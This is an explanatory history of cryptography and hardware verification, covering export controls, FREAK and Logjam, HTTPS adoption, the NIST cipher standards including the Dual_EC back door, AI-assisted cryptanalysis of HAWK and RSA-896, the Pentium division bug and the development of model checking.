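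Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, sued the government for the right to publish the source code of his own encryption algorithm online without a licence, arguing that the First Amendment protected it. The government replied that it was controlling the code's function, not its content. A district court ruled for Bernstein in 1996, and a federal appeals court agreed in May 1999.

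The victory set no lasting precedent. The appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but new export rules arrived first and the court declared the dispute moot. Other federal judges had disagreed about whether source code was mainly speech or mainly a tool, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, which also sets out how the rules changed:

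| Date | What companies could export |
|---|---|
| Late 1996 | 56-bit products, if the maker promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys |
| May 1997 | Products of any key length designed for financial transactions, after a review |
| 1998 | 56-bit products without that promise, except to embargoed or terrorist-listed countries |
| January 2000 | Retail products of any key length, after a review, except to seven countries listed as supporting terrorism |
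| October 2000 | Most products to 23 countries, including the European Union, with no separate rules for government customers |

Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the government's retreat. The internet had created a demand for encryption that the government could not ignore. Programmers abroad could add encryption to open-source software regardless of American law. The armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial products, which therefore needed strong encryption. Vice President Al Gore was running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support. Diffie and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, which had opposed the limits, but the industry's critics in government had also changed their position by then. According to the journalist Rachel Chalmers, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said the national security establishment strongly supported the new policy and had written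 its first draft.

Congress added pressure, though perhaps less than Diffie and Landau imply. They write that a bill to loosen the limits passed five House committees in 1999, but the Congressional Research Service notes that two of them, the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, approved much more restrictive versions.

The government kept some control over encryption exports. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists among the new policy's principles a review of products before sale and the power to examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armies.

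### FREAK and Logjam

Many websites kept supporting the weak export methods for old browsers after the rules that had required them ended. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could use these methods against new browsers.

Researchers at INRIA and elsewhere disclosed the FREAK attack that March. It requires an attacker who can alter traffic between a browser and a site. When the browser sends its list of methods in step 1, the attacker replaces it with a request for export-grade RSA. The site answers with a temporary 512-bit public key, signed with its proper key. The browser should have rejected the temporary key because it never asked for a weak one, but Apple's Safari and several other browsers had a bug that made them accept it.

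The attacker then factors the 512-bit number and recovers the private key. By 2015 this took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept using the same "temporary" key for a long time, so the attacker could factor it once and reuse the result. The attacker could also use the secret from step 4 to forge the check values in step 5 that should have revealed the tampering.

Logjam, disclosed two months later, did the same to Diffie–Hellman. This time the weakness was in the protocol, so even a browser that implemented it correctly was vulnerable if it accepted 512-bit primes. Most of the vulnerable servers shared one 512-bit prime. After about a week of computation for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

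Browser makers fixed the bug and began rejecting short keys, and site operators turned off the export methods. The export limits had ended 15 years earlier, but software written to comply with them was still in use because nobody could recall every copy. Most of the people at risk in 2015 had never needed an export version of any software.

### How encryption became the default

The patent expired and the export limits were lifted in the same year, but most web pages remained unencrypted for about another 15 years. At the start of 2016, only 39 percent of the pages Firefox users loaded came over HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol. Shops and banks used HTTPS, but a small site had to pay for a certificate, install it by hand and renew it, often with little obvious benefit.

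Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, removed the fee for a certificate and most of the work of getting one. It issued its first publicly trusted certificate in September 2015. Software on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge, such as placing a particular file at a particular address on the site. If Let's Encrypt finds the file, which shows that the applicant controls the site, it issues the certificate. The software renews it automatically. The challenge doesn't test whether the owner is honest, so a fraudulent shop can have a valid certificate too.

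Let's Encrypt had issued a million certificates by March 2016 and was issuing a million a day by September 2018, according to figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). By December 2025 it served more than 700 million websites (Aas, *A Note from our Executive Director*, 2025).

Browser makers gave site owners another reason to switch to HTTPS. In July 2018, Google's Chrome began labelling all unencrypted pages "Not secure". Google later announced that Chrome 154, due in October 2026, would turn on the "Always Use Secure Connections" setting by default, according to Feedbagel's *HTTPS Adoption doubled this year*.

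The latest measurements differ because they count different things. Willison put the encrypted share of Firefox traffic at about 80 percent in late 2025, while Aas reported more than 95 percent of page loads in many parts of the world. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), whose figures appear to come from Cloudflare's network, puts the share at 94.6 percent of all requests. The share is 98.6 percent for requests from people and 87.8 percent for requests from automated programs. Among the countries it highlights, China has the lowest share, at 86.8 percent, though Cloudflare handles relatively little traffic there.

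## Public standards and open competitions for ciphers

A browser and a web server can communicate securely only if both support the same cipher, so a company gains little from adopting a good cipher that nobody else uses. Few customers can judge a cipher's strength themselves. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, vendors hesitate to use algorithms outside NIST's standards because those algorithms are harder to deploy and less likely to find a market. NIST's choices therefore affect many companies that aren't required to follow them.

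### Purchase rules and FIPS 140

NIST issues its rules for federal computers as Federal Information Processing Standards, or FIPS. FIPS 140, which dates from 1994, covers cryptographic modules, the chips or software libraries that do a product's encryption. The maker pays an independent laboratory to test the module, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart issue a certificate if it passes. Federal agencies must use certified modules to encrypt sensitive unclassified data. Many government contractors and regulated companies ask for them too.

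Like the Orange Book, FIPS 140 uses government purchases to shape commercial products, but it applies to one component instead of a whole operating system. A vendor can put the same certified library into dozens of products and sell them to anyone, which is probably much of the reason FIPS 140 lasted and the Orange Book didn't. A fault of both schemes is that a certificate covers only a particular version, so a vendor that fixes a flaw needs new approval before it can sell the fixed version as certified.

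A certificate shows that a module follows the standard. It can't show that the standard is sound, which depends on how NIST arrived at it. The process has varied a great deal:

| | DES | AES | Dual_EC_DRBG | Post-quantum ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Encrypting data with a shared key | Replacing DES | Generating random numbers | Replacing RSA and elliptic curves |
| Who submitted | IBM | 15 teams from several countries | The NSA | 69 teams in the first round |
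| Who attacked it before adoption | IBM and the NSA in secret, then outside critics | Rival teams and other cryptographers, in public | A few outside researchers, with little effect | Cryptographers worldwide, for more than six years |
| Who chose | NBS, with the NSA's advice | NIST | NIST, working with the NSA | NIST |
| What followed | Standard in 1977; a purpose-built machine found a key in 1998 | Standard in 2001; still unbroken | Standard in 2006; withdrawn in 2014 | First three standards in 2024 |

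### DES: a secret compromise

In 1971 Lloyds Bank asked IBM how to protect the messages sent by its cash dispensers. IBM researcher Horst Feistel had already designed a cipher called Lucifer, and the company formed a group under Walter Tuchman to develop it for banks. In 1973 the Bureau of Standards asked companies to propose a cipher for government computers. Johnson recounts that the first offers were disappointing, so the NSA began designing a cipher itself. Then one of its officials learned of Tuchman's work, and the agency gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in.

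Some NSA staff opposed helping at all, while others thought protecting American communications mattered more than reading foreign ones. Once the agency decided to help, its staff discussed how to limit the damage. A single influential standard was attractive partly because it might drive out competing ciphers, leaving the NSA fewer to worry about.

The NSA also asked IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so an exhaustive search for a 56-bit key takes 256 times less work than for a 64-bit key and 256 times more than for a 48-bit key.

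Academic critics estimated that a machine costing about $9 million could break DES. Defenders thought the cipher was safe against almost any attack then feasible. The Bureau held a conference in August 1976 that did not settle the dispute, and it eventually promised to review the standard every five years. A Senate committee cleared the NSA of wrongdoing. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the agency had tampered with DES to weaken it, but he later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the agency had wanted a cipher strong enough to stop business competitors but not a determined government.

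The critics also suspected a back door in the S-boxes, the tables that DES uses to scramble data, because IBM and the NSA would not explain how the tables were designed. This suspicion proved wrong. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, an attack that compares how slightly different messages encrypt, and found that DES resisted it unusually well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed that the designers had known about the attack 20 years earlier, had chosen the tables to withstand it, and had kept quiet at the NSA's request.

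The secret review strengthened the tables in DES, but the secret bargaining weakened its key, and outsiders could not tell which changes to trust. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

### AES: an open contest

NIST ran the search for a replacement in public. In 1997 it invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Entrants had to explain their design choices and agree to let everyone use their cipher without royalties if it won.

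NIST accepted 15 entries in 1998, and the entrants had an incentive to attack one another's designs. Cryptographers broke Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST cut the field to five in 1999 and in 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Rijndael had also come first in a poll of attendees at the last conference. Another finalist, Serpent, had a larger margin of safety but ran more slowly in software. NIST thought all five finalists were secure enough and gave weight to speed and ease of use.

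Rijndael, a cipher designed outside the United States, became the Advanced Encryption Standard in November 2001. In 2003 the US government approved it, with its longer keys, for protecting Top Secret information.

Public attacks on AES also give a rough idea of its safety margin. The version with 128-bit keys encrypts data in ten rounds, and cryptographers test attacks on versions with fewer. The attack that Anthropic published in July 2026 was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but it works on only seven rounds. It also requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing under one key. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), calls the attack a small improvement on work from 2013 and notes that the full cipher has also survived extensive secret testing by the NSA.

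### What the standards were worth

NIST commissioned studies of the economic benefits of both ciphers. David Leech and Michael Chinworth (2001) estimated the net benefit of DES at $345 million to $1.2 billion. They looked at retail banks, which saved money by replacing paper transactions with electronic ones. They credited NIST with bringing those savings forward by several years.

David Leech, Stacey Ferris and John Scott (2018) estimated a far larger benefit from AES, at least $250 billion between 1996 and 2017. They surveyed organisations that make or use encryption and scaled the answers up to the whole American economy. The ratio of benefits to costs was 29 to 1 on their narrowest measure and 1,976 to 1 for the whole economy, so the $250 billion estimate depends heavily on the scaling.

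Both estimates also depend on what companies would have done without the standard. By 1997 they could already use Triple DES, which applies DES three times, or several newer ciphers. The DES study takes the more cautious approach of estimating how much earlier the benefits arrived. Neither study shows how much of the benefit came from an open competition, since DES was valuable without one.

### Dual_EC_DRBG: a standard with a back door

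Computers need unpredictable numbers for keys, and they usually produce them by stretching a short random seed into a long stream. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys. The NSA designed a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST published in June 2006 as one of four approved methods.

It uses points on an elliptic curve. There is a rule for adding points, and adding a point P to itself s times gives another point, sP. With a large enough curve, recovering s from P and sP was supposed to be infeasible. The standard supplied two fixed points, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number s and repeats two steps:

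1. It calculates sQ and outputs that point's horizontal coordinate, minus 16 bits.
2. It calculates sP and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret number.

Whoever chose the points could have picked a number d and set P = dQ. They could then take one output, try the 65,536 possible values of the missing 16 bits, and recover sQ. Multiplying sQ by d gives sP, which reveals the next secret number and therefore all later output. Nobody else could do this without finding d.

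In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed at a conference that the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG could contain a back door. Anyone who knew d, a secret number relating the two elliptic curve points in the standard, could predict the generator's output. Shumow and Ferguson could not tell whether anyone knew d. The NSA had supplied the points without showing how it chose them, but NIST kept the generator in the standard. A vendor could therefore use it in a module and still receive a FIPS 140 certificate. RSA's BSAFE toolkit used it by default.

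In September 2013, newspapers reported that NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an effort to insert weaknesses into encryption standards. NIST told people to stop using the Dual_EC random number generator and withdrew it in April 2014. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC the default generator in RSA's BSAFE software library. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

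Nobody has published d, so the evidence for a back door consists of the design, its origin and the leaked documents. The design alone should have been enough to reject the generator. Outsiders found the danger within about a year of publication, but they had no power to remove the generator, and NIST relied too much on the agency that had designed it.

### The post-quantum competition

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break RSA and Diffie–Hellman, and the same approach would break elliptic-curve cryptography. NIST asked for replacements in December 2016 and accepted 69 proposals a year later. Cryptographers broke several within weeks.

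Some flaws took much longer to find. Rainbow, a signature scheme, had reached the final group when Ward Beullens of IBM recovered one of its keys in early 2022 with a weekend of computing on a laptop. SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, had just advanced to a fourth round that summer when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium broke it in about an hour. SIKE had been under public review for more than four years, and their attack used a theorem published in 1997.

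In August 2024 NIST published ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a key, and two signature schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. NIST had opened another contest in 2022 for signature schemes of other kinds or with smaller signatures, and nine candidates remained by May 2026. NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) allowed about two more years for review.

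### HAWK

HAWK was the only one of the nine to use lattices. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and at CWI, a Dutch mathematics institute (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). HAWK's public key describes a disguised version of the simplest lattice, which consists of all points whose coordinates are whole numbers. The private key provides a way to undo the disguise.

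A symmetry of a lattice is a movement that leaves the grid looking the same. In 2024 researchers found an unexpected one that broke the mathematical assumption behind HAWK, and the designers revised the assumption. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) then showed that an attacker who knew a suitable extra symmetry could search a lattice at most half the size. Pulles was one of HAWK's designers. The paper presented its results as grounds for confidence in the revised assumption, because nobody knew how to find such a symmetry.

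Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a cryptographic weakness. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Two AI agents examined the crucial idea; one dismissed it too early, and the other found a way to make it work.

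| Version | Estimated work to recover a key, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a practice target | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The attack lowers the exponents in the table by 28 to 41 percent, though Anthropic describes it as cutting the effective key size in half. According to the designers' statement reported by The Hacker News (2026), the attack roughly halves the block size, a setting that largely determines how hard the lattice search is. The two full-sized versions remained impractical to break, though an attack on HAWK-512 now takes about four trillion times less computation.

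Anthropic showed the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Doubling its parameters would have restored the lost security but made HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. Larger keys also might not have been enough to keep it secure. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate attack for which the computation needed would grow much more slowly with key size, if four unproved mathematical assumptions hold.

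Open review succeeded with HAWK in one sense, because no product depended on the scheme. Mattsson had called it less mature than other schemes in *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes* (February 2026), and expected no final standards from this contest until about 2030. But human experts had examined HAWK for two years and missed an attack that, in Green's view, required no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools.

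The attack was also easy to check, since anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered a key. But the AES attack was too large to run. Claude spent about a week developing it, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. If AI systems produce many results like this, experts may struggle to check them all.

### RSA-896 and key lengths

A cipher can also lose strength without any new mathematics. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number, and 16 days later Stephen Weis used Claude to help factor the 896-bit RSA-896. Claude had adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis's computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, where one GPU-year is the work of one GPU for a year. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026)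 adds that Weis used up to 2,048 otherwise idle GPUs and that the underlying method was no faster than before.

Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, concludes that conventional computers still cannot factor RSA-2048, the usual size today. The standard formula for the difficulty of factoring supports this. It implies that a 1,024-bit number is about 30 times as hard to factor as RSA-896, and so would take roughly 900 GPU-years, or five to six months on 2,048 GPUs. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a monitoring website, uses the same kind of calculation to estimate that RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times as hard as RSA-896, which would mean a trillion GPU-years.

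These extrapolations are rough, but the gap is so wide that they don't need to be accurate. Anyone still using 1,024-bit keys should replace them because an organisation with a large data centre could now break one. The record is no reason to abandon 2,048-bit keys in a hurry, though a better factoring method or a quantum computer would be.

### Doubts about ciphers in use

Lattice cryptography had another scare in November 2026, when Anthropic found a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks therefore remain much better.

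Designers can strengthen these ciphers by enlarging each component of the lattice or by adding more components. The new attack matters because it makes enlarging components much less effective than experts had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the component size fixed at 256 and add components instead. The panel expects the attack to improve, but nobody knows whether it will ever threaten the standards.

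The weaknesses behind the NSA's December advisory are more worrying because they affect cryptography already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the ciphers but say NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected.

Outsiders have tried to work out the rest from the advisory, in which the NSA tells operators to look for algorithms missing from its approved lists. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, including the widely used P-256 and Curve25519, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified the larger curve P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out does not mean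 it is insecure. Hurst's objection is a good one, and the advisory's public wording is not enough to settle whether the 256-bit curves are weak.

### Post-quantum encryption in 2026

Adoption has gone furthest in key agreement. An adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a quantum computer exists, so key agreement needs replacing before then. Google turned on an early version of ML-KEM by default in Chrome in 2024. In October 2025 Cloudflare reported that more than half of the human-initiated web traffic on its network used post-quantum key agreement. Browsers normally combine the new method with an elliptic-curve one, so an attacker must break both.

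Signatures are further behind. A forger has to break a signature while people still rely on it, so engineers had treated replacing signatures as less urgent. The new signatures are also much larger than the old ones, and every certificate authority, browser and device has to accept them. Valsorda thinks the December advisory makes replacing signatures urgent too.

Purchasing rules are again pushing vendors to adopt new algorithms. From 1 January 2027, the NSA requires new equipment for national security systems to support its approved post-quantum algorithms. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA also wants operators to build systems whose algorithms are easy to change. For civilian systems, NIST has proposed discouraging common RSA and elliptic-curve keys after 2030 and banning them after 2035. The day after the NSA's advisory, Tsai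 collected reports that eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had urged organisations to switch as soon as possible.

### Does surviving open attack earn trust?

Anthropic and OpenAI agree with Goldwasser that ciphers "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". AES is the best evidence for this. DES and Dual_EC are evidence against trusting a standard without such testing, since in both cases the NSA helped design the standard while also wanting to read other people's messages. Public review can't remove that conflict of interest, but it lets outsiders spot suspicious design choices. NIST then has to act on what they find, which it failed to do in 2007.

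SIKE and HAWK show that surviving public review can also be very weak evidence of security. Both passed years of review because few people had tried the right combination of known ideas. If Valsorda is right about elliptic curves, which cryptographers have studied since 1985, long use doesn't guarantee security either. Green thinks public-key ciphers are particularly exposed because they need a neat mathematical structure with a hidden shortcut, and too few people have looked for flaws in these structures. Ciphers like AES are deliberately messy, which gives an attacker less structure to exploit.

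Years of review are therefore a poor measure of how hard people have tried to break a cipher, especially now that a model can do in 60 hours what specialists failed to do in two years. CIRG recommends standardising ciphers that use different kinds of mathematics, even if some are slower, and designing systems so that operators can replace a cipher quickly. It also asks AI companies to publish which ciphers their models failed to break, what the models tried and how much effort they spent. This would give engineers a better reason to trust those ciphers than their age.

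## Chip design: a costly error and checking without hand-written proofs

Outside experts can attack a published cipher for years before anyone depends on it. Chip designs are usually trade secrets, so a chip maker has to find its own mistakes, and it has to do so before manufacture because replacing a chip means shipping a new one. In 1994, a mistake that Intel had missed proved expensive for the company.

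### The Pentium division error

Intel's Pentium processor, which went on sale in 1993, divided numbers twice as fast as standard binary division would, because it found two binary digits of the answer at each step instead of one. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a study of the chip's circuits under a microscope, explains the method. The Pentium did long division in base 4 and looked up each digit of the answer in a table of 2,048 entries, using the leading bits of the divisor and the remainder. Each digit could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, so a negative digit could make up for an earlier one that was slightly too high. In decimal, 29 can similarly be written as three tens minus one.

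Many of the entries were for combinations that never occur, and the designers set these to 0. But they misplaced the edge of the unused area, so 16 entries that should have held 2 also held 0. A division could reach five of those 16.

Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, explains the effect of the faulty entry. Suppose the divisor is just under 1.5 and the remainder just under 4. The correct digit is 2, so the chip should subtract 2 × 1.5 = 3, which leaves 1, and multiply the result by 4 for the next step. With the faulty entry, it subtracts nothing and multiplies 4 by 4. The register can hold only numbers from −8 to 8, so 16 wraps round to 0 and the remainder is lost.

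The best-known example is 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, which the engineer Tim Coe found. Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, gave the correct answer as 1.33382045 and the Pentium's as 1.333739. Multiplying the Pentium's answer by the divisor gives about 4,195,579, which is 256 too small.

Intel's own staff found the error in May 1994, judged it trivial and quietly corrected the design. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found it independently that October while studying prime numbers. Intel's technical support dismissed his report, so he emailed magazines and colleagues, and the news spread online.

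Intel estimated that a typical user would get a wrong answer once in 27,000 years. At first it replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. IBM, which had a competing processor, estimated that errors could occur every few days, and on 12 December it stopped shipping Pentium computers. A week later Intel offered everyone a replacement. Intel's 1994 annual report put the cost at $475 million before tax. Tech Monitor reported that this covered replacement chips and the write-down of unsold stock. Intel's profit for the quarter was $372 million, according to The Moscow Times.

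Pratt's experiments help explain why the estimates could differ so much. For random numbers, about one division in 9 billion went wrong. But when he subtracted a millionth from small whole numbers and divided the results, one division in 400 had an error of at least one part in a million. *Intel's $475 million error* mostly agrees with Intel, because Nicely seems to be the only person who noticed the fault in real work. But anyone could reproduce it by typing in two numbers, which made Intel's assurances hard to believe.

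### Why testing missed it

Koe reported in conference slides on the Pentium that Intel's engineers emulated the chip for trillions of clock cycles before making it, and ran all the major operating systems on the emulated chip. The division procedure takes 34 cycles, so 9 billion random divisions would take about 300 billion cycles, a small part of that total. A long run of random divisions might therefore have exposed the fault, but running operating systems and ordinary applications was unlikely to.

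*The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) shows why the faulty entries were hard to reach. The divisor must have ones in the fifth to tenth places of its binary fraction, and the calculation can reach a faulty entry only from the entry directly below it. Pratt adds that designers who believe an entry is unreachable will not write a test for it.

He also warns that proofs checked by hand create false confidence. Robert Colwell, the architect of Intel's next processor, claimed that this had happened with the Pentium when engineers shrank an older table and relied on a faulty proof that the smaller one would work. *Intel's $475 million error* rejects this story because the previous processor did not use a table for division. Intel blamed a script that had left out five entries while copying the table, but the pattern of 16 missing entries fits a mathematical mistake better.

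### What a mistake costs a chip maker

A software company can fix a fault once and send the new version to everyone cheaply. The Pentium's table was part of the silicon, so Intel could not change it after manufacture. Programmers found that they could avoid the fault by detecting risky divisors and multiplying both numbers by a constant before dividing, but they would have had to add this to every program that used the chip's division.

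Intel's next processor, the Pentium Pro of 1995, could load up to 60 corrected instructions into its internal control program each time it started. Intel had designed this feature for its own debugging, then realised it could also repair chips already sold. Such patches have made some hardware faults much cheaper to fix, but they can't change most of the circuitry.

Intel's incentive to verify was therefore different from the one the Orange Book had tried to create. Honeywell would have had to recover the cost of a proof from customers, and its marketing staff thought few would pay. Intel bore the cost of its mistake, so it could justify verification even if no customer asked for it.

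### Model checking on a small example

Chip makers could not expect every engineer to write proofs, so model checking, which needs none, suited them.

Suppose two processes, A and B, share a printer that only one may use at a time. A flag shows whether the printer is free or busy, and each process follows three rules:

1. If it is idle and the flag is "free", it becomes ready.
2. If it is ready, it sets the flag to "busy" and starts using the printer.
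3. If it is using the printer, it sets the flag to "free" and becomes idle.

The property to check is that A and B never use the printer at the same time. The model checker starts with both processes idle and finds every state reachable in one step, then every state reachable in two, and so on. Each state below lists A, B and the flag, in that order.

| Steps from the start | New states |
|---|---|
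| 0 | idle, idle, free |
| 1 | ready, idle, free; idle, ready, free |
| 2 | using, idle, busy; ready, ready, free; idle, using, busy |
| 3 | using, ready, busy; ready, using, busy |
| 4 | **using, using, busy** |

The last state breaks the property. The checker reports the steps that lead to it: A finds the printer free, B finds the same, A starts printing, and then B does. Testers could easily miss this, because it happens only if B checks the flag in the short time between A's check and A's next step.

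One remedy is to make checking and setting the flag a single step that nothing can interrupt. The system then has only three reachable states: both idle, A printing and B printing. None of them is bad, so the search has proved the property.

The corrected design can still violate a different property, which is that any process that wants the printer eventually gets it. A could take the printer again every time it becomes free, leaving B to wait forever. The checker can find this too, by finding a loop of states in which B never gets the printer. Engineers write both kinds of property in temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always" and "eventually".

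### State explosion

Real designs have far too many states to list. In *Model Checking*, their lecture on receiving the Turing Award for inventing the method, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) point out that an n-bit counter has 2ⁿ states, so a 64-bit counter has about 18 quintillion. Clarke's model checker of the early 1980s examined about 100 states a second and would have needed nearly six billion years to visit them all.

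The first big improvement was to work with whole sets of states at once. In 1986 Randal Bryant of Carnegie Mellon University published an efficient way to use binary decision diagrams, or BDDs. A BDD describes a set of states through a chart of yes-or-no questions about their bits, leaving out repeated or irrelevant questions. For example, the even values of a 64-bit counter number about nine quintillion, but the chart needs only the question of whether the last bit is 0.

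Ken McMillan, a new doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, realised in 1987 that a model checker could use these diagrams. The checker starts with a BDD for the initial states, repeatedly calculates another that adds the states reachable in one more step, and stops when a step adds no new states. In *Symbolic Model Checking*, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) used the method on systems with 10²⁰ states, and later refinements handled some with more than 10¹²⁰.

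The size of a BDD depends on how regular the set is. Multiplication is especially bad because the diagram for the middle digit of a product grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order of the questions.

In the late 1990s Clarke's group turned to SAT solvers, programs that look for values that make a logical formula true. The formula describes a run of k steps that breaks the property. In the printer example, the solver would find no solution for one, two or three steps, but would find the faulty run for four. Armin Biere, who helped develop the method, reported a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory elements in which the shortest route to an error had 37 steps. The formula had four million variables, and the solver took 69 seconds.

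If the solver finds no error, there could still be one beyond the number of steps it searched. To prove the property this way, an engineer must also show that longer runs can't reach any new states, which is often difficult. Still, Clarke and colleagues thought in 2009 that this bounded search was probably the most widely used kind of model checking, since finding subtle errors is valuable even without a proof.

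### From universities to chip companies

Clarke tells the early history in a chapter of Grumberg and Veith's *25 Years of Model Checking* (2008). In January 1981, after a conference paper on temporal logic had puzzled him, he spent hours drawing small state diagrams and working out which formulas were true of them. His first guess was often wrong, so he looked for a way to automate the task, then realized that the automated method could check real designs. He and his doctoral student Allen Emerson, working at Harvard, published the method that year. Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis independently developed nearly the same method in France. The first program at Harvard had a bug, which its creators discovered while demonstrating it to a visitor.

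Few people were impressed at first. Clarke told Communications of the ACM that theorists thought the idea trivial, while system builders thought it too theoretical. Robert Kurshan of Cadence, which sells chip-design software, writes in another chapter of Grumberg and Veith that the American government spent far more on automated theorem proving until 1990.

Clarke moved to Carnegie Mellon in 1982, and his students soon began checking circuits. One of them, Bud Mishra, found a mistake in a design in a standard textbook. The NSF, ARPA and the Semiconductor Research Corporation funded the group. Chip companies jointly pay for university research through the corporation, so its funding gave the researchers a direct link to possible users.

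McMillan's program, SMV, helped convince those users. Dill (2025) recalls in *Ken's Graduate Career* that it was free, well documented and the first symbolic model checker that other people could readily use. In 1990 McMillan and an engineer at Encore Computer used it on the Gigamax, a machine whose processors shared memory, and found several subtle bugs in the rules for keeping the processors' copies of data consistent. Large hardware companies later adopted SMV.

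Hardware was easier to verify than software. Clarke and colleagues explain that a tool can automatically translate a circuit description into an exact model with a finite number of states, while the meaning of a C program is harder to define precisely. Automatic translation also avoids a problem at the System Development Corporation, where mathematicians and programmers had gradually stopped working closely together. Designers could keep working while a separate team checked their latest version.

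### Tools for sale

Kurshan describes two obstacles to selling these tools. Model checkers could handle only parts of a chip, so someone had to specify what each part should do. Companies did not want their designers to spend time on this, and the testers often couldn't work it out. The tools also used incompatible ways of writing properties, so a customer would have had to rewrite the properties for each tool it wanted to compare. In his account, no chip maker seriously considered the technology until ordinary testing became more expensive than overcoming these obstacles.

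The largest companies built their own tools. *Formal Property Verification*, a set of personal study notes and so a weak source, lists groups at Intel, IBM, Motorola, Siemens and Bell Labs in the early 1990s, then start-ups such as 0-In, Verplex and Jasper around 2000, and then the large vendors of design software. Staff also moved from chip companies to software vendors. Ziyad Hanna, for example, presented Intel's internal tools in 2002 and was speaking for Cadence by 2015.

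A common language made tools easier to compare. IBM had developed its own language, Sugar, and Intel had developed ForSpec. In 2005 the IEEE issued a standard, the Property Specification Language, which combines features of the two kinds of temporal logic those languages were based on. Engineers could then write a property once and try it in several tools.

### Proofs of arithmetic at AMD and Intel

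BDDs work poorly for multiplication, so model checkers alone could not establish whether a chip's arithmetic was correct. However, Bryant used BDDs to check a division table like the Pentium's. According to Edelman, the method confirms that every entry keeps the remainder within its permitted range, which the Pentium's faulty entries did not. But it checks only the table, and Edelman was unsure whether it could work directly on the chip.

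In 1995 Intel's competitor AMD used a proof assistant called ACL2 to check the division algorithm of its K5 processor. ACL2's developers, J Moore and Matt Kaufmann, worked with AMD's Tom Lynch to prove that the algorithm always gave a correctly rounded answer. ACL2 came from the same family of provers that SRI had used in its military security projects. The proof covered a mathematical description of the algorithm, not the finished circuit. AMD also had a marketing reason to care about division, since its advertisements told customers they would not have to double-check their maths.

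Intel combined the two approaches. Its engineers simulated a circuit with symbols in place of numbers, so that a single run covered many inputs. They then used a theorem prover to join the results into a proof about a whole operation. Intel used this system in production from about 1999. Schubert says in *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* that the main aim on the Pentium 4 was to prove the design correct rather than to find bugs.

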